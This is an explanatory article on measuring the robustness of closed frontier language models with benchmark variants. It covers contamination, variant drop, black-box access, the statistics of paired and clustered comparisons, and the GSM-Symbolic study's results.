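# Measuring the robustness of closed frontier language models on variant reasoning benchmarks

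## What outsiders can test when a model is closed

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates which words are likely to come next. Developers train it on very large collections of text by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine the calculation. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on one or more language models. Researchers test these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report their accuracy, the percentage of questions they get right. GSM8K, one of the best-known benchmarks, contains more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

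A model may score highly on a benchmark because it can solve the problems, or because its training text contained the same problems with their solutions and it reproduces answers it could not have worked out. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by changing the problems slightly, or writing new ones, and checking whether accuracy drops.

The leading commercial models are closed, which means that their developers release neither the weights nor the training data, and outsiders can reach them only through a product or an API (application programming interface). Through the API, a program sends a text request, called a prompt, to a model on the developer's servers and receives the answer. By contrast, anyone with enough hardware can download and run an open-weight model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026)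 describes a closed model as a system in which text goes in, a hidden procedure processes it, and text comes out. The procedure may include the provider's own instructions to the model, filters, web search or several models working together. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the outsider's position "black-box access" and describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

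### What a tester sees

The tester always sees the model's answer, and the API usually reports how many tokens (words or fragments of words) the model used. Careful testers keep records of both. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many models through the same benchmarks, publishes logs of the outputs, scoring and token counts for most of its own tests, and runs most models on each test 8 or 16 times.

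Some APIs also return log probabilities, which give the model's likelihood for each piece of text it produces. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) calls this "gray box" access. Log probabilities show how close a model came to giving a different answer, but they have become harder to get. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message indicating that reasoning models do not support them. On Google's forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* why they had vanished, and was told that Gemini 3 models no longer return them, by design. Anthropic's Claude did not provide them either when *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) described the workaround of sending the same text many times and counting how often each continuation comes back. If 18 of 20 replies to a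 problem give the answer 33, the model's probability of answering 33 is roughly 90%, though this estimate is crude and takes 20 requests.

Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text would be the obvious place to look for signs of memorisation, but developers mostly withhold it. According to OpenAI's documentation, the API shows the number of reasoning tokens but not their text. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, users get at most a summary written by a different model, and the newest Claude models return no reasoning text by default. A prompt that tries to draw the hidden reasoning into the answer may be refused. Testers also cannot switch off the reasoning on Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra to see what the model answers without it.

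Outsiders also cannot see the serving system, which is the hardware and software that run the model. Much of the sampling procedure, which picks each word from the likely candidates partly at random, is hidden too. Some APIs let testers adjust the sampling, but Michaelov and colleagues note that none offers fully repeatable output. The same question can therefore get a right answer on one run and a wrong one a few minutes later.

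### One problem in five versions

Outsiders still have to choose the questions well. The table shows a short, made-up word problem and four ways to change it.

| Version | Text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Maya buys 4 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 12 pencils. She gives 15 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left? | 33 |
| Surface variant | Tomas buys 4 crates of lemons. Each crate holds 12 lemons. He gives 15 lemons to his neighbour. How many lemons does he have left? | 33 |
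| Parametric variant | Maya buys 6 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 11 pencils. She gives 14 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left? | 52 |
| Irrelevant detail | Maya buys 4 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 12 pencils. Nine of the pencils are red. She gives 15 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left? | 33 |
| Newly written twin | A theatre has 9 rows of 11 seats. On Friday the audience fills 62 seats. How many seats stay empty? | 37 |

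The original is the published benchmark problem. A variant is a changed version that has a known correct answer and should need the same reasoning. A surface variant changes the names, objects, wording or layout but not the mathematics or the answer. A parametric variant changes the numbers, and so usually the answer, but keeps the method. The irrelevant detail about red pencils tests whether the model ignores a number it does not need. The twin shares no text with the original and matches it only in difficulty and type. If its author keeps it private or writes it after the model's training has ended, the twin is a held-out question, which should not be in the model's training data.

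Testers can produce surface and parametric variants in bulk from a template, which is the original problem with blanks in place of its names and numbers. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made 50 variants from each of 100 GSM8K problems this way in *GSM-Symbolic*. The template also needs conditions on the values that fill the blanks. In Maya's problem, the number of boxes times the pencils per box must be at least the number she gives away, or she ends up with a negative number of pencils.

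Three further terms follow from the example. Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data: Maya's problem and its solution on a web page that the developer collected, say. Robustness is the degree to which accuracy stays the same when someone changes a problem in ways that should not matter, such as turning pencils into lemons. The variant drop is the accuracy on the originals minus the accuracy on their variants, in percentage points:

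variant drop = accuracy on originals − accuracy on variants

A model that solves 95% of the original problems and 88% of the variants has a variant drop of 7 points. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) instead subtracts the original score from the variant score, so a drop is negative. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) makes each kind of change at five levels of severity and records a "Collapse Point", the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's score on the unchanged problems. This shows how much disturbance a model tolerates, but the threshold for a model that starts at 95% is 76%, so a steady loss of 10 points would not register.

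### Why accuracy falls

If a tester finds the 7-point drop, there are at least six possible explanations, and several can hold at once. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that the model had memorised the originals.

A model may fail a variant because it reproduces a stored solution to the original problem. Outsiders can test for this by comparing its results on the originals with its results on new problems of equal difficulty, and by checking which wrong answers it gives as well as how many. For example, a model that answers 33 to the version with 6 boxes is repeating the answer to the original. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) applied this idea to 25 classic logic puzzles and 149 variants whose small changes altered the correct answer. Leading models were close to perfect on the familiar puzzles but did much worse on the variants, often because they gave the solution to the original puzzle.

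*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) deleted the question from each problem, leaving only the facts. OpenAI's GPT-4o still gave the original answer in 36.61% of cases. This is weaker evidence of memorization than it seems, because a model could infer the missing question from the facts. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) uses a cleaner design. It prevents models from writing out their reasoning, then compares their performance on the original problems and on equally difficult versions with new numbers. A model that does better on the originals under these conditions has probably memorized them. The test requires answers without reasoning, which several of the newest closed models do not allow.

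A variant can be harder than the original problem. If the template fills its blanks with 47 boxes of 68 pencils, the method stays the same but the arithmetic gets harder. Testers can account for this by comparing variants with fresh problems whose numbers are the same size, or by including number size in the statistical analysis. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose number ranges meant to stay close to those of GSM8K, but Długosz and colleagues found that the integers in Mirzadeh's main set of variants were systematically larger than in the originals.

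A model's score may drop because a variant is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong. If a girl with 48 pencils "gives her brother and sister 15 pencils", she has 33 left if they share the 15, but 18 if each of them gets 15. A key can be wrong because someone changed the numbers and forgot to recalculate the answer. Testers can check for these problems by comparing the drop on all variants with the drop on those that people have solved independently and agreed on. Automatic checks help with large sets. Golsefid accepted a paraphrase only if a language model judged that it still implied the original text and kept the same answer, though such a judge can miss the same ambiguity that misleads the model under test.

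A model may be marked wrong because it refused to answer or was cut off. OpenAI warns that a response can reach its token limit during the hidden reasoning, before any visible text appears, and a content filter can also interrupt it. A scoring program that looks only for a final number marks both cases as wrong. It can also reject answers because of their format. Epoch AI recorded 15% for one model on a four-choice test, where blind guessing would give 25%, because the program did not accept the form of the model's answers. Testers should count such cases separately and rerun them with a higher limit. Excluding them instead would skew the score, because the problems that exhaust the limit tend to be the hard ones.

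If a tester runs the original problems in March and the variants in June, the provider may have changed the model in between. Running both sets in mixed order on the same day, against the same dated version, removes most of this risk. Repeating some originals at the end helps check whether the model changed during testing.

A drop in score may be due to chance, since another 100 equally good questions, or another run of the same ones, would have produced a slightly different score. Testers therefore need to compare the drop with how much scores vary when nothing relevant has changed, which can be a lot. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings with one open-weight model on a 198-question science test, the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. *GSM-Symbolic* had reported a general decline, but when Długosz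 and colleagues reanalysed 20 of its open-weight models, they found a significant change in only eight.

### Why a steady score settles little

Suppose the model scores 95% on both the originals and the variants. This reflects better on the model than a drop would, but it too is ambiguous.

Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and the problems they generated from them, so a later model may have been trained on both. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how new benchmarks quickly spread into code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, through which even a benchmark with restricted access can reach training data. A model trained on thousands of problems from the pencil template will handle the next one well and show no variant drop, so only a held-out question can expose the contamination.

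Both scores may also be near 100%, in which case the problems are too easy to separate a model that reasons reliably from one that reasons just well enough for grade-school arithmetic. Equal scores also do not rule out contamination, because a model may have memorised every original problem and still be able to solve each variant by calculation. The test then shows that memorisation did not inflate the score much, which is often what a user wants to know, but it does not show that the benchmark was absent from the training data.

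If the variants have smaller numbers than the originals, the easier arithmetic can offset the loss of a memorised answer. A closed system may also have help that the tester does not know about. Michaelov and colleagues cite an experiment in which a system with access to a calculator did better at arithmetic than its language model alone. A hidden tool of that kind could remove a drop in score on changed numbers without any change in the model's own ability.

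### Four comparisons that are easy to confuse

Studies of benchmark variants are used to answer several different questions, and people often quote evidence about one as if it settled another. Some invented scores show the difference.

| | Originals | Variants | Variant drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, January | 96% | 90% | 6 points |
| Model B, January | 86% | 85% | 1 point |
| Model A, June | 92% | 90% | 2 points |

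Whether Model A's accuracy drops depends on its results on two sets of problems, the originals and their variants. The best evidence is a paired comparison of each original with its own variants, rather than of the two overall averages, because some problems are harder than others in every version.

To tell whether Model A beats Model B, both must be tested on the same problems under the same settings. In January, Model A scores 10 points higher than Model B on the original problems and 5 points higher on the variants. Model A is less robust, since its score drops 5 points more than Model B's, but it is still the better choice for someone who needs correct answers to new problems.

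Testing whether Model A drops more than Model B requires all four January scores. Model A drops 6 points and Model B drops 1, a difference of 5 points. Each score has its own chance error, so this question needs more data than the others. The difference between the drops also needs its own statistical test. A common mistake is to conclude that the models differ in robustness because only one has a statistically significant drop. The original scores matter too, since Model B already fails 14% of the original problems, and failing the variants of those problems cannot add to its drop.

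Model A's variant drop has shrunk from 6 points to 2 since January because its accuracy on the original problems fell by 4 points while its accuracy on the variants stayed the same. The smaller drop therefore doesn't show that the model has become more robust. To find this out, a tester needs the separate scores for originals and variants, the January answers, and the exact model version and settings. If the developer has since withdrawn the January version, nobody can run it again to check the result.

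Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models can support evaluation and comparison "only in principle", because providers do not guarantee stable versions and outsiders cannot separate the language model from the system around it. They accept two narrower uses. A high score can prove that some system managed the task at least once, and if versions were stable, testers could compare closed systems as whole commercial products, without claiming to know why one does better. This standard is workable for variant tests. A score drop measured on a named product on a given date is a finding about that product, and any claim that its language model reasons or recalls needs the further comparisons above.

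## When a score difference is larger than chance

Before testers look for the cause of a variant drop, they need to know whether chance alone could have produced it. Suppose a tester gives a closed model 100 original problems and one variant of each. The model solves 90% of the originals and 85% of the variants, a variant drop of 5 points. Matching each original with its own variant gives these invented counts:

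| | Variant right | Variant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Original wrong | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The model newly fails 8 problems, which means that it solves the original but not the variant, and it newly solves 3.

Much of current practice goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from Anthropic. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a larger, unseen population of possible questions. The benchmark score then estimates the model's accuracy on that population, and standard statistics describe how far off the estimate may be. Later researchers mostly build on this idea or dispute the formulas. Even so, *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers included any statistical test.

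### The standard error of one score

Suppose the model has probability p of answering a randomly drawn question correctly. Each answer scores 1 or 0, and the average score is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

With N independent questions the variances add up, so the number of correct answers has variance Np(1 − p). Dividing that number by N gives the accuracy and divides the variance by N². The standard error is the square root of the result:

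standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

A score of 90% on 100 problems has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points. Such estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 96%. The 85% score on the variants has a standard error of 3.6 points. Because the number of problems is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many problems.

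AI developers who plot error bars almost always use one standard error on each side, a range that covers the true value only about 68% of the time. Two such bars can fail to overlap even when the difference between the scores is well within chance, so readers of published charts should check what the bars show.

Someone who knows only the two overall scores has to treat them as independent. The variances then add, so the standard error of the drop is √(3.0² + 3.6²) = 4.7 points and the 95% margin is about 9 points. A drop of 5 points is well within that margin.

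### Comparing each problem with its own variant

The calculation above throws information away, because 89 of the 100 problems gave the same result in both versions. A paired comparison looks at the change on each problem. Give each newly failed problem +1, each newly solved problem −1 and every other problem 0. The average is (8 − 3)/100 = 0.05, which is the variant drop. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

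11/100 − 0.05² = 0.1075

The standard error is √(0.1075/100), or 3.3 points, and the 95% margin falls from about 9 points to about 6. The margin is smaller because the two sets of results tend to move together, which their covariance measures. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which here is 0.09 + 0.1275 − 2 × 0.055, again 0.1075.

The data are therefore compatible with anything from a gain of about 1 point to a drop of about 11, so they establish neither a drop nor robustness.

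McNemar's test uses only the 11 problems whose result changed. If the variants are no harder for the model than the originals, each change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 8 or more heads in 11 tosses is 232/2,048, or about 11%. Doubling it, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.23. This is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the variants are no harder, not the probability that chance caused the drop. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this drop does not qualify.

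By the same arithmetic, 100 problems can establish little. If 11 results changed, only a split of 10 to 1 or 11 to 0 would be significant. Even if the model solved no new problems, it would have to fail at least 6 that it had previously solved for the difference to be significant, since a 5 to 0 split gives p = 0.06.

A common shortcut replaces the coin tosses with a bell curve. In this case it gives p = 0.13 instead of 0.23, because 11 changes are too few for the approximation to be accurate. The free Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses the exact calculation whenever fewer than 25 results changed. The choice can also matter with larger counts if p is close to the 0.05 threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two open-weight models whose scores differ by 0.46 points on a benchmark of 10,042 questions. The approximate test gives p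 = 0.049 and the exact test gives p = 0.054.

With 1,000 problems and the same rates, the model would newly fail 80 and newly solve 30, so the drop would still be 5 points. The paired margin would shrink to about 2 points, and the p-value would be far below 0.001.

### Data noise and prediction noise

A score varies for two reasons. Data noise comes from the choice of questions: another set of 100 might happen to include more hard ones. Prediction noise arises because the model answers the same question differently on different tries. The formula p(1 − p) already includes both. Suppose question i has its own success probability pᵢ, and these probabilities average p over all questions. Then

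p(1 − p) = [average of (pᵢ − p)²] + [average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

The first bracket is the data variance, the spread in difficulty between questions. The second is the prediction variance, the spread between tries on a single question. Multiplying out the brackets confirms the equation, because the average of pᵢ² cancels.

A score of 90% on 100 problems can come from different mixtures of data noise and prediction noise. If the model always solves 90 of the problems and never solves the other 10, all the variance is data noise. If it solves each problem nine times out of ten, all the variance is prediction noise. If it always solves 80 problems and has an even chance on each of the other 20, the total variance of 0.09 splits into 0.04 for data and 0.05 for prediction. The standard error is 3 points in all three cases, and one answer per problem is not enough to tell which case applies.

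Repeating each question K times and averaging the answers changes the standard error to

√((data variance + prediction variance / K) / N)

Repeating the same questions averages out the luck in the model's answers, but it doesn't correct for a set of questions that happens to be unusually easy. In the intermediate case, ten tries per question reduce the standard error from 3.0 to 2.1 points, and no number of tries can bring it below 2.0.

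For a fixed number of requests, new problems reduce the noise more than repeated tries do, because they shrink both parts of it. But new problems take work to write and check, while more tries cost only API fees. With ten tries on each of 100 problems, the correct method is to average the tries for each problem and calculate the standard error from the 100 averages, because the 1,000 answers are not independent.

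The spread between whole runs is also misleading, because all runs use the same questions and differ only through prediction noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on this spread alone. The spread is an imprecise measure even of prediction noise. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, estimates based on the five totals had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on the individual answers.

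Some testers try to remove prediction noise by lowering the temperature, which makes the model favour its most likely words. Miller advises against this. Suppose a model's chance of being right on a set of true/false questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the prediction noise but triples the data variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, fit this account. Data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total barely changed. Lowering the temperature thus turned prediction noise, which testers can average away over repeated tries, into data noise, which they can't. Where an API still supplies log probabilities, testers can use them to remove the prediction noise for short answers without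 written reasoning. Otherwise they have to rely on repeated tries.

### How large the two kinds of noise are in practice

Miller set out this division and recommended averaging, but did not measure how much it helps. Wang measured it and calls the method all-pairs comparison. For every pair of models tested on a benchmark, Wang compared the two question by question and calculated the standard error of the difference. Where there were several answers to each question, Wang also split the variance into its data and prediction parts. For MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model. The full collection covers more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and settings.

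When two models of similar accuracy p each answer the same N questions once, the paired standard error of the difference between their scores is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/N), the standard error of a single score. Readers can use this to check published results quickly. If two models score around 80% on a 500-question benchmark, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so a difference below about 3.5 points could easily be chance.

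Prediction noise was also usually larger than data noise in these paired comparisons. Current models find mostly the same questions hard, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out when testers compare two models on the same questions. The randomness of each model's answers does not cancel. On MATH500 the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. Wang's example of what this means in practice uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and two models that each solve about half of them:

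| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing removes most of the data noise and averaging removes most of the prediction noise, so using both helps much more than using either alone.

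Wang compared different models on the same questions, but the reasoning should also apply to a variant test, which compares one model on two versions of a question, when the versions are about equally hard. In the 100-problem example, if the model always solves 80 of the problems in both versions, and solves each of the other 20 half the time as an original and a quarter of the time as a variant, its scores would average 90% and 85%. On average, it would newly fail 7.5 problems and newly solve 2.5, which closely matches the counts in the table. Nearly all the variance is then prediction noise (0.0875, compared with 0.01 for data). With ten tries at every original and variant, the 95% margin would fall from about 6 points to under 3, and the same 100 problems would be enough to detect the 5-point drop.

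Near the level of blind guessing on multiple-choice tests, the noise is larger than Wang's rule predicts. Wang's data come only from questions with right or wrong answers, and Wang did not adjust for groups of related questions. Averaging also changes what a test measures. A model that solves the originals 95% of the time and the variants 70% of the time is less reliable on the variants, and the averages show this. But a user who asks each question many times and takes the most common answer might see no drop.

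### How many problems a test needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If the true drop is 5 points and the rates of change are those in the example, a test with 100 problems and one try each would detect the drop only about a third of the time.

The standard formula for the number of problems is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the paired difference / (smallest difference of interest)²

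The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With a variance of 0.1075, detecting a 5-point drop takes about 340 problems. In Miller's own example, which assumes no prediction noise and a correlation of 0.5 between two models' results, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000. With 198 questions and similar assumptions, but with prediction noise included, increasing from one try per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

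Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. With 100 matched problems and one try at each, a drop must be at least 6 points to be significant under McNemar's exact test. If the true drop is 5 points, every significant drop will overstate it, and researchers who publish only significant drops will report drops that are too large.

Kotawala found that several well-known software tools for these calculations handle only unpaired comparisons, and that users may try to correct the result themselves by multiplying it by one minus the correlation. For models that score 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

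### Comparing the drops of two models

Suppose a second model takes the same 100 pairs of problems. It newly fails 6 and newly solves 5, so its drop is 1 point. The first model's drop is 4 points larger, which might suggest that the second is more robust.

Each drop has a standard error of about 3.3 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between the drops is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7 points, which brings the 95% margin back to about 9 points. Comparing two models therefore cancels the precision gained by pairing originals with variants. Detecting a real 4-point difference between drops with 80% power would take roughly 1,070 matched problems.

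The tester can make the comparison somewhat more precise by pairing a second time, subtracting one model's change in result on each problem from the other's. The standard error of those 100 differences accounts for any variants that cause both models to fail. Averaging over repeated tries also helps. If both models behave like the one with 20 uncertain problems, ten tries would reduce the margin to about 4 points.

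### Fifty variants of one problem are not fifty problems

*GSM-Symbolic* has 100 templates with 50 variants each, for a total of 5,000 questions. For a score of 90% on a set that size, the simple formula gives a standard error of only 0.4 points. But the formula assumes that the questions are independent, and a model that misunderstands one version of Maya's pencil problem will probably misunderstand many of the others.

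Statisticians call such a group of related questions a cluster. Let m be the number of questions in each cluster and r the correlation between the scores of two questions in the same cluster. If each score has variance v, the sum of m scores has variance mv from the questions themselves, plus rv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv × (1 + (m − 1)r)

The factor 1 + (m − 1)r, called the design effect, is how many times larger the variance is than it would be with independent questions. With m = 50 and r = 0.3 it is 15.7, so the 5,000 questions give about as much precision as 5,000/15.7 = 318 independent ones. The standard error of a 90% score is then 1.7 points instead of 0.4. Adding more variants of the same 100 templates barely helps, because even an unlimited number would give only as much precision as 100/0.3, or about 333, independent questions.

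Real values of r vary widely. Miller measured the effect of clustering in tests of Anthropic's closed models. One test, MGSM, resembles a variant benchmark because it consists of 250 grade-school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Allowing for the clusters raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies an r of about 0.28. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the same adjustment tripled the standard error.

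Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a much higher correlation, about 0.74, between variants from the same *GSM-Symbolic* template. At that value, 5,000 questions from 100 templates give only as much information as about 134 independent questions. Qiu used one small open-weight model and averaged 16 tries per problem, which removes most of the prediction noise and so raises the correlation. The correlation for a leading closed model could be quite different. When Qiu drew sets of 100 problems from 100 templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 10 variants from each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 51% of the time.

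A low correlation can also matter if the clusters are large. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, into its 14 subjects. For one pair of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, the correlation within subjects was 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, the design effect was 31.5. This raised the number of questions needed to confirm the gap between the two models' scores from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

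For a variant drop, the simplest remedy is to subtract each template's average score on its variants from its score on the original. With 100 templates, the standard error then comes from 100 differences, however many variants there are. Many designs average 50 variants per template but try the original only once, which leaves the original's score much less precise. Repeating the originals is an inexpensive way to fix that. If there are only a few templates, even methods designed for clusters understate the uncertainty. With ten templates, Qiu's cluster-based 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time. Qiu got close to 95% by taking the correlation from earlier results on other templates. Shared templates also complicate the statistical dispute over *GSM-Symbolic* itself, as *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) acknowledges.

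### Small tests and scores near 100%

The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that testers should not rely on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models with known accuracy and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Intervals did worse for smaller tests, comparisons between models and tests with clustered questions. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the observed scores, failed in much the same way.

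The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points at 100 questions is an average over models of every accuracy from 0% to 100%. The errors are much worse near the ends of the scale, where many current models score on older benchmarks. A model with a true accuracy of 98% has a 13% chance of solving all 100 problems. If it does, the formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0/100) = 0 and an interval containing only 100%, which excludes the true accuracy.

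If a model's true failure rate is q, its chance of solving 100 independent problems without a failure is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 3%, so a perfect score on 100 problems is still compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. More generally, a perfect score on N problems is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/N, so ruling out a rate above 0.3% takes 1,000 problems without a failure. A model with perfect scores on 100 originals and their 100 variants may therefore still be a point or two less accurate on variants.

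For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which never goes below 0% or above 100%. It runs from 96.3% to 100% for 100 correct answers out of 100, and from 82.6% to 94.5% for 90 out of 100. They also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from the assumption that every accuracy is equally likely and update it with the results. In their simulations, only the Bayesian method was reliable for small paired comparisons.

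This dispute with Miller is narrower than the title suggests, since both sides accept the usual formulas for tests with thousands of questions. Kotawala's simulations help show how many questions are enough. With 500 questions, five common paired tests all had false-alarm rates within about 1 percentage point of the intended 5%. A tester with 100 problems and few changed results should use an exact or Bayesian method, which has no extra cost and can give a noticeably different answer, as with the p-values of 0.13 and 0.23.

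### Many comparisons

Studies of variants usually test more than one model or more than one kind of change. Suppose a researcher tests 20 models, none of which has a real drop, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm for each. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 p-values would have to be below 0.0025. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never stricter. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) compared two closed models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, on 546 cases. Only Gemini was right on 17 cases and only Grok on 6, which gives a p-value of 0.035. Holm's correction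 for four comparisons raised this to 0.104, so the difference was no longer significant.

Chandrahas applied the same method to published scores for nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The developers had published only overall scores, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. Some of the three gaps might have been significant in a paired test, which requires answers to individual questions.

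In Kotawala's study of 40 comparisons between small open-weight models, the Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons roughly doubled the number of questions needed. With the correction, the benchmarks were too small to reliably confirm 14 of the score gaps, up from 11 without it. Testers can limit the number of extra questions by deciding in advance which few comparisons matter. They can also fit one statistical model to all the results together, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) proposes. Adding problems until a difference becomes significant creates a similar risk of false alarms, since each check gives a chance difference another opportunity to look significant. Kotawala estimates that a test that allows for constant checking also needs about twice as many questions.

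### When only the published questions matter

All of this assumes that the questions represent a larger population. Some readers may object that they care only about the questions in the benchmark, and that the model's scores of 90% on the originals and 85% on the variants are facts that need no error bar.

The objection is partly right. Kotawala accepts that a gap on exactly these questions is a fixed quantity and needs no hypothesis test. Wang concedes less, saying that only prediction noise counts in such a case, and gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public. Similarly, if a model solves a famous open problem, a larger sample would not improve on that achievement. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes the distinction in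 its method. As ExecutiveGov summarises it, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is an estimate for a broader population of similar ones.

Even on a fixed set of problems, a score from one run depends partly on chance, because the model may answer differently next time. In the example with 20 uncertain problems, dropping the data noise reduces the margin only from 6.1 points to 5.8. Even someone interested only in these 100 pairs can't tell from one try at each whether the model would do worse on the variants in another run. With ten tries, the margin is 1.8 points for the fixed set and 2.7 for the wider population, so the choice between the fixed set and the population starts to matter.

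Which sources of noise the error bar should include depends on the claim. If a tester writes a variant of every problem in a benchmark and asks whether the published versions inflate the score, the originals are the whole population, so their selection adds no noise. The variants are still a sample, because the template could have produced other numbers. If the tester uses only 100 of the benchmark's problems, the selection of those problems adds noise too. A claim that a model reasons, or that it fails when the numbers change, extends to problems it hasn't been tested on, so the error bar must include noise from both the selection of problems and the generation of variants.

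## Grade-school problems with changed names, numbers and added details

In October 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published what became the best-known variant test of language models. They rewrote 100 GSM8K problems with new names and numbers, and 22 of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. They also added a detail to each problem that didn't affect the answer, and every model's accuracy fell sharply. Posts about the study drew millions of views, and people still cite it as proof that language models cannot reason. Later researchers have disputed its statistics, its choice of numbers and the wording of the added details.

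### How the test worked

The team turned each of the 100 problems into a template and set conditions on the values that could fill it, commonly that a division must come out even. Software checked that the original values met the conditions and produced the original answer. The team then read 10 generated versions of each template. After testing all the models, they rechecked every question that fewer than two models had solved. This check catches badly broken questions, but it misses an ambiguous one if at least two models happen to give the expected answer.

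The team arranged the variants, 50 from each template, into 50 sets of 100 problems. Each prompt included eight worked examples from GSM8K and an instruction to think step by step, followed by the question. Of the 25 models, 21 were open-weight and fairly small. The four closed ones came from OpenAI, and two of them, o1-mini and o1-preview, were early models trained to reason at length before answering. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

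| Model | Originals | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers had little effect on the closed models' scores. GPT-4o lost 0.1 points, o1-mini gained 1.5, and the other two lost 3.3 each. Most of the open-weight models lost between 3 and 12 points. When only the names changed, scores stayed close to those on the original problems, so the new numbers caused most of the decline.

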